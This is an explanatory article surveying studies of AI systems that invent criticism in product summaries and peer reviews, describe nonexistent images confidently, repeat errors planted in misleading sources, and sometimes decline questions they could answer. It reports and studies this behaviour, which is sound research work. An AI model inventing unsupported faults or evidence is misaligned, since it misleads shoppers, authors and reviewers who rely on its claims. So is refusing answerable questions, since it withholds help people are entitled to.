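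The invented complaint about a short cord lowers the score by 0.2 points, while leaving out the one real complaint lowers it by less than 0.01. A developer who optimized for this score would therefore have little reason to make summaries include rare faults. In practice the invented complaint would lower the score by less than 0.2, because similarity is graded and the complaint would get partial credit for resembling a real claim.

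The score also can't detect an exaggerated count. "Many users complain about the stiff lid" reduces to the same claim as "one user found the lid stiff," and one matching review is enough to give that claim a full consistency score.

An example in the paper suggests that people don't follow the counts strictly either. Eight customers reviewed a pair of children's dance tights, and the only complaint, made by two of them, was that the tights ran small. All three human-written summaries mentioned this or advised buying a larger size, but left out some equally common praise. That seems sensible, since a shopper can act on a warning about size. So giving criticism more than its proportional share of a summary isn't necessarily a mistake, if a reviewer actually made the criticism.

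### Do summaries lean negative?

If models invent faults, their summaries might be more negative than the originals. Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego partly tested this in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). They had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, with one review or interview per summary. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed.

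The framing changed in 26.42% of cases on average across both kinds of text. For product reviews alone, the rates Alessa and colleagues reported for the six models average about 22% and range from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both small open models.

An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes the direction of each change for four of the models:

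| Change between review and summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 21.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Neutral or negative to positive | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Neutral or positive to negative | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The most common change was from positive to neutral, but the models also toned down criticism, and summaries that wrongly became positive outnumbered those that wrongly became negative. Three of the four models shifted up and down the scale about equally often, while Phi-3-mini shifted down about twice as often as up. These results don't support a general claim that models lean negative or positive.

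The measure is also noisy. Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with customers' star ratings for 500 reviews and found 92% agreement. If the model misjudged 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, those errors alone could produce a mismatch in up to 15% of review-summary pairs. The real figure is probably lower, since the model may make the same mistake on a review and its summary. Still, judging errors could explain much of the change measured in the models with the lowest rates.

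A change of framing also doesn't require an invented fault. In one of the paper's examples, a customer liked a tablet's apps but was returning it because of poor storage, weak speakers and a short battery life. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, even though every fault in the summary came from the review. A summary can also include an invented fault without a change of framing. For example, adding "the cord is a little short" to a glowing summary of a kettle would probably leave the label positive. Counts of framing changes therefore don't measure how often summaries contain unsupported criticism.

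Alessa and colleagues tried to reduce framing changes by making negative words less probable while Llama 3 8B summarized reviews. The rate of framing changes fell only from 14.5% to 13.6%. If an excess of negative words had caused most of the changes, the rate should have fallen further.

### What the purchase experiment measured

The San Diego study is better known for its finding about shoppers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios, and that customers were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary. That figure is a difference in percentage points. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the rates as 83.7% with summaries and 52.3% with original reviews, so a purchase was about 60% more likely in relative terms.

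The comparison applies only to cases in which a model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, as Alessa and colleagues explained to the paper's reviewers. Among the four models with published directions, that happened with about 4% of reviews, so such summaries appear to be fairly rare. The experiment shows that a wrongly positive summary can strongly affect what people say they would buy. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading one.

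The 60% hallucination rate that Live Science reported for questions about the products came from a separate test, in which models judged whether news items were true. It therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of product summaries.

### Why counting can't identify the cause

Human checks can show how often a system writes criticism that its source doesn't support, but they are much less useful for finding out why. The 2021 study does rule out two explanations for its own system. Its summarizer learned only to predict professional summaries, without rewards based on human ratings, and no user asked it for cons. Reward for guessing and compliance with a request therefore can't explain the criticism it invented, and a model can invent faults without either.

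The support figures can't show whether the invented criticism came from the genre prior or from a failure to notice absence. When the system wrote that some owners found the watch too small, it may have given a common complaint a high probability even though no review mentioned it. It may also have processed the reviews poorly and missed that the complaint was absent. Training on selected reviews could have helped with either problem, since it encourages a model to use its input.

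All four explanations remain possible for a current assistant that was trained with rewards and is asked by a shopper for cons. If evaluators found that 10% of the cons it listed had no support in the source, that figure alone would not rule out any of them.

The 70.48% from 2021 isn't a false-alarm rate either, because Bražinskas and colleagues didn't separate products whose reviews contained a complaint from those whose reviews contained none. Some of the unsupported cons may have replaced a real fault, as with the glass containers and their loose seals, and others may have been listed for products whose reviews contained no complaints.

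The crowd workers also didn't record whether an unsupported con was a common complaint or an unusual one. To tell stock criticism from other inventions, researchers would have to compare summaries of many products and see whether the same few complaints keep appearing regardless of what customers wrote.

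## Studies of which complaints recur whatever is being judged

If an assistant lists a short cord as a con for every kettle, shoppers learn nothing about any particular kettle from that complaint. Researchers have looked for such repeated complaints in peer review, where experts judge papers submitted to a conference or journal. ICLR and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, publish many of their reviews, so researchers can compare human and machine criticism of the same papers.

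### How the comparison works

A researcher has a model review many papers, then splits the human and machine reviews into separate complaints. People or another model sort the complaints into types, such as unclear writing or missing code. For each type, the researcher can calculate a gap in percentage points:

gap = 100 × (share of the model's complaints − share of the human complaints)

If 20% of a model's complaints and 8% of the human complaints concern missing code, the gap is 12 percentage points. Each set of shares adds up to 100%, so if the model's share for code is higher than the human share, its share for something else must be lower.

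A gap between models and people shows only that they emphasize different things. A stricter test is whether a complaint changes when the paper changes. A model that uses the paper's content should complain about missing code more often when the paper provides none. If it complains just as often when code is provided, the complaint doesn't depend on the paper.

### The demands that experts rejected

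*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of human and machine reviews, using models that are now several generations old. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus each reviewed 20 papers on language processing, half accepted and half rejected. Experienced researchers read these 60 reviews and 380 human ones sentence by sentence, marking a sentence as deficient if it was wrong, unconstructive, too subjective or critical without evidence. Du and colleagues didn't tell the researchers judging the machine reviews that a model had written them.

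The annotators marked 14% of the machine sentences and 6% of the human ones as deficient. The most common defect in the machine reviews was a demand for something outside the paper's scope, such as more experiments, additional tasks or languages other than English. Such demands made up 30.49% of the deficient machine sentences and 4.35% of the deficient human ones, or about 4.3% of all machine sentences and 0.3% of all human ones.

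These demands only partly fit the definition of stock criticism. The text may fully support the statement "The paper tests only English", but the annotators objected to treating this as a weakness when the paper never set out to cover other languages.

The models also gave stock praise. They called all 20 papers well written, including three that both the human reviewers and the senior reviewer in charge had found unclear.

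Du and colleagues also measured how specific each review was to its paper, using a score that can be written as

specificity = average of log(*n*/*O*) × log(*m*/*R*)

For each sentence, *n* is the number of sentences in its review and *O* is roughly how many of them resemble it. The total number of reviews is *m*, and *R* is roughly how many of them contain a similar sentence. With 20 reviews, a complaint that appears in all of them scores zero because log(20/20) = 0. Human reviews scored 6.04, and those from the three models scored between 3.34 and 4.09. Part of this difference may come from comparing one model with many people, since any single reviewer tends to reuse phrases.

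### Favorite complaints differ between models

A larger benchmark also found that models are lenient about writing, but it found no single complaint overused across the models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They sorted the points in the human and machine reviews under 19 criteria and calculated the gap between the two for each criterion. The table shows three of the models.

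| | Missing code or data | Poor writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +1.0 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | −11.8 |

All 12 models devoted a smaller share of their complaints to poor writing than people did. For missing code or data, the difference between the model's share and people's was 16.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini but close to zero for three other models, so not all language models have a habit of complaining about missing code. Learning from broadly similar text wouldn't obviously produce such different habits, which suggests that later stages of training matter too.

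The instructions may have encouraged some complaints. Li and colleagues asked the models to assess each paper on a list of dimensions that included reproducibility, while the human reviewers used their conferences' own forms. But every model received the same list, so the list alone can't explain the differences between them. A model that receives only the paper may also miss code that the authors submitted separately.

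The most common complaint also varies between studies. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. The models complained more often than people that a paper didn't compare its method with enough existing ones, and less often about how much computing the method needed.

### A steady number of faults

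If criticism depends on what a paper contains, weak papers should receive more of it than good ones. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) tested this by counting the concepts mentioned in each review. Human reviews of weak papers contained 50% more concepts than human reviews of good papers, but GPT-4o's reviews of weak papers contained only 5.7% more.

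If a model finds about the same number of faults in every paper, it should be wrong more often about the better ones. Annotators in Du and colleagues' study found this pattern in machine reviews, marking 18% of sentences as deficient when the paper had been accepted and 10% when it had been rejected. In human reviews, they marked 5% for accepted papers and 7% for rejected ones. The machine figures come from only ten papers in each group and include deficient sentences of every kind, not only complaints.

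Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, counted the strengths and weaknesses that eight models listed when reviewing nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected. Each model listed a fairly constant number of points per paper, with about as many strengths as weaknesses. The human judgments averaged about 1.8 strengths and 3.6 weaknesses per paper, and the numbers varied much more from paper to paper.

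The prompt probably explains part of this pattern. It ended with a template that had three entries for strengths and three for weaknesses, and the two Llama models listed 3.17 and 3.15 on average. The models may have just been filling in the template, so the steady count is weak evidence for a genre prior. An experiment that varied the number of blank entries could separate the template's effect from that of a genre prior.

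The weaknesses also had little effect on the models' verdicts. Although ICLR had rejected every paper in the sample, GPT-4o recommended rejecting only 28% of them, and the smaller Llama model fewer than 1%. The models may have listed three weaknesses because the form called for them, but they could also have been too lenient in their verdicts.

Shin and colleagues found that models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticized a lack of it. A reviewer can ask for more experiments without knowing the earlier work, but has to know that work to call an idea old, and the paper may not mention it.

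### Criticism from the appendix

Newer models tie much of their criticism to particular passages. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked two OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and two Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5, for conference-style reviews of recent papers with long appendices, which hold supplementary details and extra results after the main text. They then asked each model to identify the section on which it had based each weakness it listed.

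On average, 62% of the weaknesses that models listed in papers submitted to ICLR 2027 drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of those in human reviews from 2021 to 2024. Only 14% of the weaknesses listed by models relied on the appendix alone, and most of the others compared it with the main text. For example, one review noted that an equation and two appendices gave different weights for the same term.

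A model has to use the paper itself to find a mismatch like that, because recalling what reviewers usually say wouldn't reveal it. This criticism therefore counts against the idea that machine reviews consist only of stock complaints. The change also seems recent, since less than 30% of the weaknesses the older GPT-5 listed under the same procedure involved the appendix.

A model can base its criticism on the text and still misjudge what matters. Ghosh and colleagues found that much of this criticism concerned technical details far from the paper's main idea. The models also repeatedly asked for more runs, significance tests and confidence intervals. These are standard demands, but asking for more runs isn't stock criticism if an appendix really does report only one.

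Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether the weaknesses were correct, though they judged from reading examples that many were. The human and machine reviews also covered different papers from different years. The papers reviewed by models had appendices of at least 15 pages, compared with at least 10 for those reviewed by humans. The longer appendices gave the models more to criticize, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

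### When several reviewers raise the same problem

Reviews of the same paper can also repeat one another. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers lacked the diversity of perspectives in human peer review.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured the change in real conference reviews. A language model extracted the problems each review raised and matched them across reviewers. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the review that raised fewer. If one review raises four problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 25%.

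At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Gusev also used a program that detects machine-written or machine-edited text. Across both years, two reviews it flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. When a model rewrote old human reviews without changing their points, overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so similar wording explains only part of the difference.

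When several reviewers raise the same complaint about one paper, they may have found the same real fault or they may all be repeating a stock criticism. Comparing complaints about different papers should help distinguish the two. Gusev found an overlap of only 0.1% to 0.2% between different papers, but this doesn't rule out stock criticism, because the matching rule required the same problem in the same part of the paper. "Too few runs of the translation experiment" and "too few runs of the image experiment" would count as different complaints.

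### Evidence for a verdict that is already fixed

Unlike in the studies so far, the model doesn't choose the complaint in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026). A reviewer supplies a bare verdict, such as "clarity is a weakness," and the model expands it into a full comment with evidence from the paper under review. This is like asking the assistant to explain why a kettle's cord is a problem before anyone has established that it is.

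For the main test, a program reduced each human reviewer comment to a topic and a label of strength or weakness. Twelve openly available models expanded these into new comments. The same program then checked whether each new comment covered the intended topic in enough detail. If it did, another model, o3-mini, judged the evidence.

The published counts for the first attempts add up to 1,104 comments that reached the evidence check, and 62% of them passed. The pass rate ranged from 44% for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 66% for Qwen3-32B. The other 38% includes comments whose evidence was fabricated and comments whose evidence was too vague or weak. Lu and colleagues don't report fabrication separately, so the judge could have marked at most 38% as fabricated. When they asked models to replace failed evidence, 158 of 388 revised comments passed.

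Even that ceiling is uncertain, because the judge's instructions list the verdict, the machine comment and the original human comment as inputs, but not the paper. Without the paper, the judge would have had trouble recognizing invented details. Two graduate students who did read the papers each agreed with the judge on 72% of the comments they shared with it, and with each other on 83%.

The instructions also exempt some comments from needing evidence, including statements that something is missing, such as "the paper lacks human evaluation." But many stock complaints take this form, and they can be false. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a review that says a method doesn't extend to problems with more than two categories, although the reviewed paper's appendix has a section on this.

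A separate trial suggests that people readily accept such expansions. Six doctoral students used the system to review 14 papers, and in 73% of 81 cases they accepted its comment without changing their request. Nearly half of their requests contained only a topic and a verdict. However, the students could choose among several versions, and their acceptance doesn't prove that the evidence was real.

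The experiment can't show what a model does with a false verdict, because every verdict in the main test came from a human reviewer who presumably had a reason for it. The models also had to return exactly one comment for each verdict, so they couldn't answer that the writing was clear. Researchers could test both points by reversing some verdicts and allowing the model to disagree. If a model wrote equally confident comments for "clarity is a weakness" and "clarity is a strength" about the same paper, those comments would be weak evidence of how clear the paper was.

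### Boilerplate in limitations and risk sections

Lists of limitations and risks are especially prone to stock content because a vague item is unlikely to be wrong. In Du and colleagues' study, one machine review included the warning that a paper's focus on pretrained models might limit its use where such models are unavailable or unsuitable. The same sentence would fit most papers in the field. Models also repeat limitations that authors have stated, but those at least have support in the source.

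People wrote this way before language models did. Companies listed in the United States must describe the main risks to their business, and some of the risks they list would apply to any company. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has discouraged these generic risks and required companies that include them to put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors." Companies also have a reason to list too many risks, since listing an extra one does little harm and omitting one may lead to a lawsuit. A model trained on such documents would learn that a risk section includes generic items whatever the company's business.

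Human reviewers also respond to the fields in a form. For its 2023 conference, ICLR added a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, which reviewers filled in before ChatGPT was released. The share of overlapping problems that involved clarity, novelty or reproducibility rose from 42% the year before to 50%. When Gusev deleted the field's contents from the reviews, overlap fell by 1.1 percentage points. Deleting a different field from the next year's reviews reduced overlap by 0.2 points. The new field seems to have led reviewers to repeat each other slightly more, although the problems they named may have been real.

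Risks are harder to check than faults. Reviews can show that nobody complained about a kettle's cord, but no business plan can rule out a competitor cutting its prices. The useful test is again whether the list of risks changes with the plan. Suppose a model lists supply problems, new competitors and the loss of key staff for both a village bakery and a satellite company. Each risk may be real, but the list doesn't help either owner unless the model connects the risks to something in the plan, such as the bakery's reliance on one flour mill.

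### Common complaints and common faults

The main objection to all these frequency comparisons is that a complaint may be common because the fault is common. Many papers do lack code or report results from too few runs. Human reviewers may overlook such faults or not bother to mention them, so a model that mentions them more often could be the better reviewer.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 papers provide no code. Human reviewers complain about missing code for 44 papers, and two models each complain about it for 60.

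| | 60 papers without code | 40 papers with code | Total complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Model B | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Both models complain about 16 more papers than people do, so comparing frequencies can't distinguish them. Model A is right every time, so its false-alarm rate for this type of complaint is zero. Model B complains about 60% of papers whether or not the code exists, which makes its false-alarm rate 60%.

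To tell invented complaints from warranted ones, researchers need to know which papers have the fault. Li and colleagues report how often models complained about missing code, but not how often it was actually missing. Researchers could quickly check each paper for code, then calculate the complaint rate separately for papers with and without it. The same approach would work for significance tests and repeated runs, but less well for novelty, on which experts often disagree.

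Experts can judge reasonably consistently whether a criticism is supported. Duan and Li had 18 experts label defects in 1,800 machine reviews of 50 papers. Two people labeled the same 90 reviews, and their agreement on criticism without evidence was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dataset is weak evidence of how often these defects occur in ordinary use, because Duan and Li had instructed models to produce particular defects in most of the reviews. But labeling ordinary machine reviews the same way could show which common complaints are supported.

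Papers with code may also be clearer or more thorough, so a model might complain about them at a different rate because of those qualities instead of the code. Researchers can rule this out by adding or removing only the code in a paper and asking for a new review.

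## Experiments that take the evidence away

Deleting the code from a paper tests only one complaint. Researchers have also deleted most or all of a source and left the request unchanged. If the model's criticism stays the same, the model didn't need the source to produce it.

A shopper might ask for the kettle's cons but forget to paste the reviews. If the assistant lists a short cord anyway, the complaint must come from the request and the prior. If it asks for the reviews instead, the result is harder to interpret, because the assistant might still invent a con when given forty favorable reviews. Removing one piece of evidence and leaving the rest of the source intact is closer to the shopper's situation than removing everything.

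### Reviews of a blank paper

In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues gave an empty paper to three peer-review systems, all running on the 2024 model GPT-4o. LLM Review praised the paper's "novel methodology" and called the writing good. The other two, AI Scientist and AgentReview, recognized that the paper was empty.

All three systems used the same model, so that model could evidently detect an empty paper under some instructions. LLM Review's prompt has four sections to fill in, covering the paper's significance and novelty, reasons to accept it, reasons to reject it and suggestions for improvement. This prompt is a plausible cause of the difference, but Ye and colleagues show only one review of the empty paper from each system, so the difference could also be due to chance.

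They then added content in steps and compared the average ratings on a ten-point scale:

| Content | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Every system rated a paper cut off after its introduction at least 95% as high as the whole paper. This is weak evidence of invention because the ratings varied little anyway. Ye and colleagues noticed that LLM Review listed strengths and weaknesses in a similar tone whatever a paper's quality, and a system like that will also rate a fragment much like a whole paper. An introduction also states a paper's main claims, and no humans rated the same fragments for comparison. We can't tell from the ratings whether the weaknesses listed for a fragment had any support in it.

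When a paper contains criticism of itself, models use it. Ye and colleagues took 500 papers whose authors had stated limitations and found that machine reviews matched those limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. In one case, the authors acknowledged that they had relied mainly on one benchmark and hadn't fully tested two larger models, and the machine review listed both points as weaknesses. The paper supports both claims, so the model was doing more than repeating stock complaints. A stronger test would be to delete the limitations sections and request new reviews. Any limitation that reappeared would have come from the rest of the paper or from the model's prior.

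*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which its reviewing system had to judge whether a paper had a strong research background. Given only the title, the system produced an answer unrelated to the paper instead of indicating that the information was missing.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the blank-paper test with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that current models link much of their criticism to particular passages. However, this finding relies on each model's own account of where a weakness came from. Deleting a paper's appendix would test those accounts directly, because any weakness based only on the appendix should then disappear.

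### Questions about missing images

Tests with images have covered many more models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes one in which OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggests that models can learn to be overconfident because training rewards it highly. That would fit the reward-for-guessing explanation, but o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward.

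In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the nonexistent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time.

That is far above OpenAI's 9%, but differences between the studies could explain the gap. They used different questions, and Asadi and colleagues ran some models with little or no reasoning before the answer. Their judge model counted every response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. They also noticed that models acknowledged missing images more often in consumer apps than through developer interfaces, so people using the apps may see this behavior less often than the test suggests.

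When asked to identify an object in an astronomy picture that did not exist, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. The most common complaints in machine-written reviews also vary between models.

In one part of the study, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease much more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. These invented diagnoses resemble stock criticism such as the complaint about the cord, because both are typical of their genre and have no support in the source. But the prompt said that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis," so the user may have misled the model.

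The wording of the question may also influence what a model invents. GPT-5, asked whether a nonexistent chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, reported clear lungs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to look for signs of diabetic eye disease in a nonexistent photograph, described bleeding and fatty deposits. The reassuring report was as unsupported as the alarming one. These are single answers from different models, so they only suggest that wording has an effect.

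### Instructions that presuppose evidence

Asadi and colleagues repeated their test with the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," which sounds like a safeguard. Most models then described nonexistent images 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction presupposes that there is visual evidence and doesn't cover the case where there is none. A developer who told the kettle assistant to "base the cons on the reviews" could make the same mistake.

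In another comparison, GPT-5.1 answered multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks without the images. It was generally more accurate when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for the best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of working, one that treats the image as present and a more cautious one for guessing. The difference in accuracy shows that the wording changes how the model answers, but it doesn't identify the internal cause.

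In the same study, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which shows how much a question can reveal about its answer. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model used its source. Similarly, a model could list a con that happens to be true of the kettle without using the reviews.

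### Why training leaves the gap open

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical account of these answers. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. With *A* for the answer, *V* for the image and *Q* for the question, the gap in their training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

loss without image − loss with image = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

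where the right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, ignoring the image costs almost nothing, so training does little to discourage it.

The same quantity can be calculated for the 1,000 invented kettles in the slot calculation. There are only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether a professional summary lists a con, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Knowing whether the customer reviews mention a fault removes about 0.03 of those bits. A perfect predictor would use that information, but a model that ignored it would be only slightly worse at predicting whether the summary lists a con. The reviews matter much more for predicting which con it lists.

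Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training data contain no questions with the image missing, so the loss never affects what a model does in that case. If the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually go with such a question, then

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question),

summed over possible images. Pictures tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, so the imagined image is likely to show a disease. The averaging is an assumption, but it fits the medical results.

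Their experiment supports the point about missing examples. They trained ten openly available models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image, and the models were supposed to decline in the last three cases. Before this training, the models treated a blank or wrong image as valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases, and afterward in 3% to 18%. The errors on blank images disappeared, and most remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also led models to decline questions that had the right image, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

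*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two mechanisms by which a model might describe a missing image. The model may answer directly from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. The researchers recorded the internal activity of two open models and trained small classifiers on it to detect responses that barely changed when the image was removed. On radiology questions, a simple classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time, and one that compared matched pairs of responses was right 96% to 97% of the time. So the problem leaves some trace in the models' internal activity, but the researchers present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test.

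### Sources that cover part of a question

The shopper's forty reviews cover the boiling time and the noise but contain no complaints, which is different from being blank or missing. Mohammadi's pilot study is closer to this situation. In it, one added instruction cut unsupported claims from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Each model answered each of the 30 cases five times, which gave 150 responses per model and prompt. Mohammadi built traps into the cases where the material covered only some parts of the question. One question is whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether the family is covered. One version of the material includes the facts that the applicant pays and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but omits what the payment buys. A model can easily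 answer that healthcare is free for the whole family, but the material doesn't support that.

Without the added instruction, Claude Haiku's rate of unsupported claims varied from 40% on a question about family rights to 97% on one about automating job applications. Each figure is based on about 40 uncovered parts, so the differences are only rough, but the high average doesn't come from a single question.

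Mohammadi describes the addition as one sentence, but it is two. The first is "Answer only from the reference material above." The second, unlike the instruction about visual evidence, allows for gaps by telling the model to point out any part the material doesn't cover instead of answering from its own knowledge. Mohammadi didn't test the two sentences separately, so either could be responsible for most of the improvement.

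### What the instruction left behind

Once the models had the instruction, most of the remaining errors exaggerated claims in the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No," and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5." In the kettle example, the same kind of error would be to claim that every kettle has a stiff lid because one customer's did. Telling a model to stay within the source may not prevent this, because the complaint does come from the source.

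Mohammadi's judge model was also least reliable on exaggeration. After the instruction, Claude Haiku as judge flagged an unsupported addition in 2% of its own answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% and 19%, respectively.

Mohammadi also labeled three batches of ten responses by hand, with 30 parts per batch, without seeing the judge's verdicts. He and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts when the labels had no separate category for answers with an unsupported addition. After he introduced that category, agreement fell to 18 of 30, partly because he made labeling mistakes himself, which suggests that people also find it hard to tell an answer from a slightly exaggerated one. With clearer rules, he agreed with Claude Haiku on 20 of 30 parts and with Claude Sonnet on 22 of 30.

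The effect of the instruction depends much less on the choice of judge. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, Claude Haiku's unsupported claims on uncovered parts fell from 85% to 2%, and Llama's from 93% to 9%. This result is therefore more trustworthy than the pilot's comparison between the two models, which changed with the judge.

RAGAS, the scoring tool that penalizes responses for saying that information is missing, did worse than Mohammadi's own judge. It matched his hand labels on whether a response contained any unsupported claim for 15 of 20 responses, compared with 19 for the judge. RAGAS also counts advice and arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported. Mohammadi doesn't consider this a defect, since the tool measures only whether a response stays within its source.

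The pilot is small. Both judges are Anthropic models, and one of them was also one of the two models tested. Claude Haiku's result with the instruction was nearly perfect, so comparing it with stronger models would require harder cases.

### An explicit option to abstain

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions whose answers were missing from the source. Llama answered only 3% to 4% of them, even without an instruction to abstain. Under Mohammadi's original prompt, it had made unsupported claims on 90% of uncovered parts.

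Two features of Setiawan's setup probably help explain this. The basic prompt already told the model to answer only from the supplied passages. For every response, the model also had to fill in a form with a field for its decision, "answer" or "abstain," which gave it a place to report a gap. The questions also differed. Setiawan asked for specific facts from Wikipedia that the models rarely knew, while Mohammadi asked for advice on topics such as immigration, where general knowledge easily suggests an answer. Neither study varied the form alone, but developers could easily test a "none reported" option in a list of cons.

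Setiawan's main finding is that three small models, explicitly told to abstain when information was insufficient, answered far more often when the evidence was misleading than when it was missing. To create misleading evidence, he took a passage that answered a question, replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and placed the altered passage among four that didn't contain the answer. The models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When it was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

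Repeating a planted error is a failure if the goal is truth, but the definitions used here count it as a supported claim. If a competitor posts a fake complaint about the kettle's cord, an assistant that reports the complaint is summarizing its source correctly. Setiawan's result therefore has little bearing on stock criticism. It does show that telling a model to check whether the source contains an answer won't stop it from repeating a false one.

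One remedy Setiawan tried was to have the model answer once with the passages and once from memory, then abstain if the two answers conflicted. This cut the rate of answers to misleading questions to 13.3%. But when the passages were good, the model abstained on about half of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Relevant text that lacks the answer

A source can discuss the right topic at length without answering the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a source sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. By that test, the forty reviews are sufficient for "What drawbacks do these reviewers report?", to which the answer is none, but not for "What are this kettle's drawbacks?", because the reviewers may have missed some. A user could easily type either question and mean the same thing.

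Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given a source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without a source and 52% with one, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the source often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when it didn't. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a source may increase a model's confidence. If so, an assistant could be more likely to invent a con when given forty favorable reviews than when given no reviews at all.

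The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the source was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they had a good chance of guessing it, as with yes-or-no questions. A developer who made them abstain whenever the source was insufficient would lose those correct answers. That loss matters for a quiz, but much less for a shopper who asked what the reviewers said.

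*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared missing information with other reasons to abstain. It started with questions that leading models could answer, then edited the question or source to introduce one of six problems, such as missing information, a contradiction or a false premise. Some edits were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the others, it had to choose the code for that problem.

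Models handled missing information better than any other problem. The best overall refusal accuracy was 73.0% with a single passage (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several documents (DeepSeek-R1). These figures understate how often models recognized that something was wrong, because a refusal with the wrong code counted as an error. Models often used the "missing information" code for other problems too.

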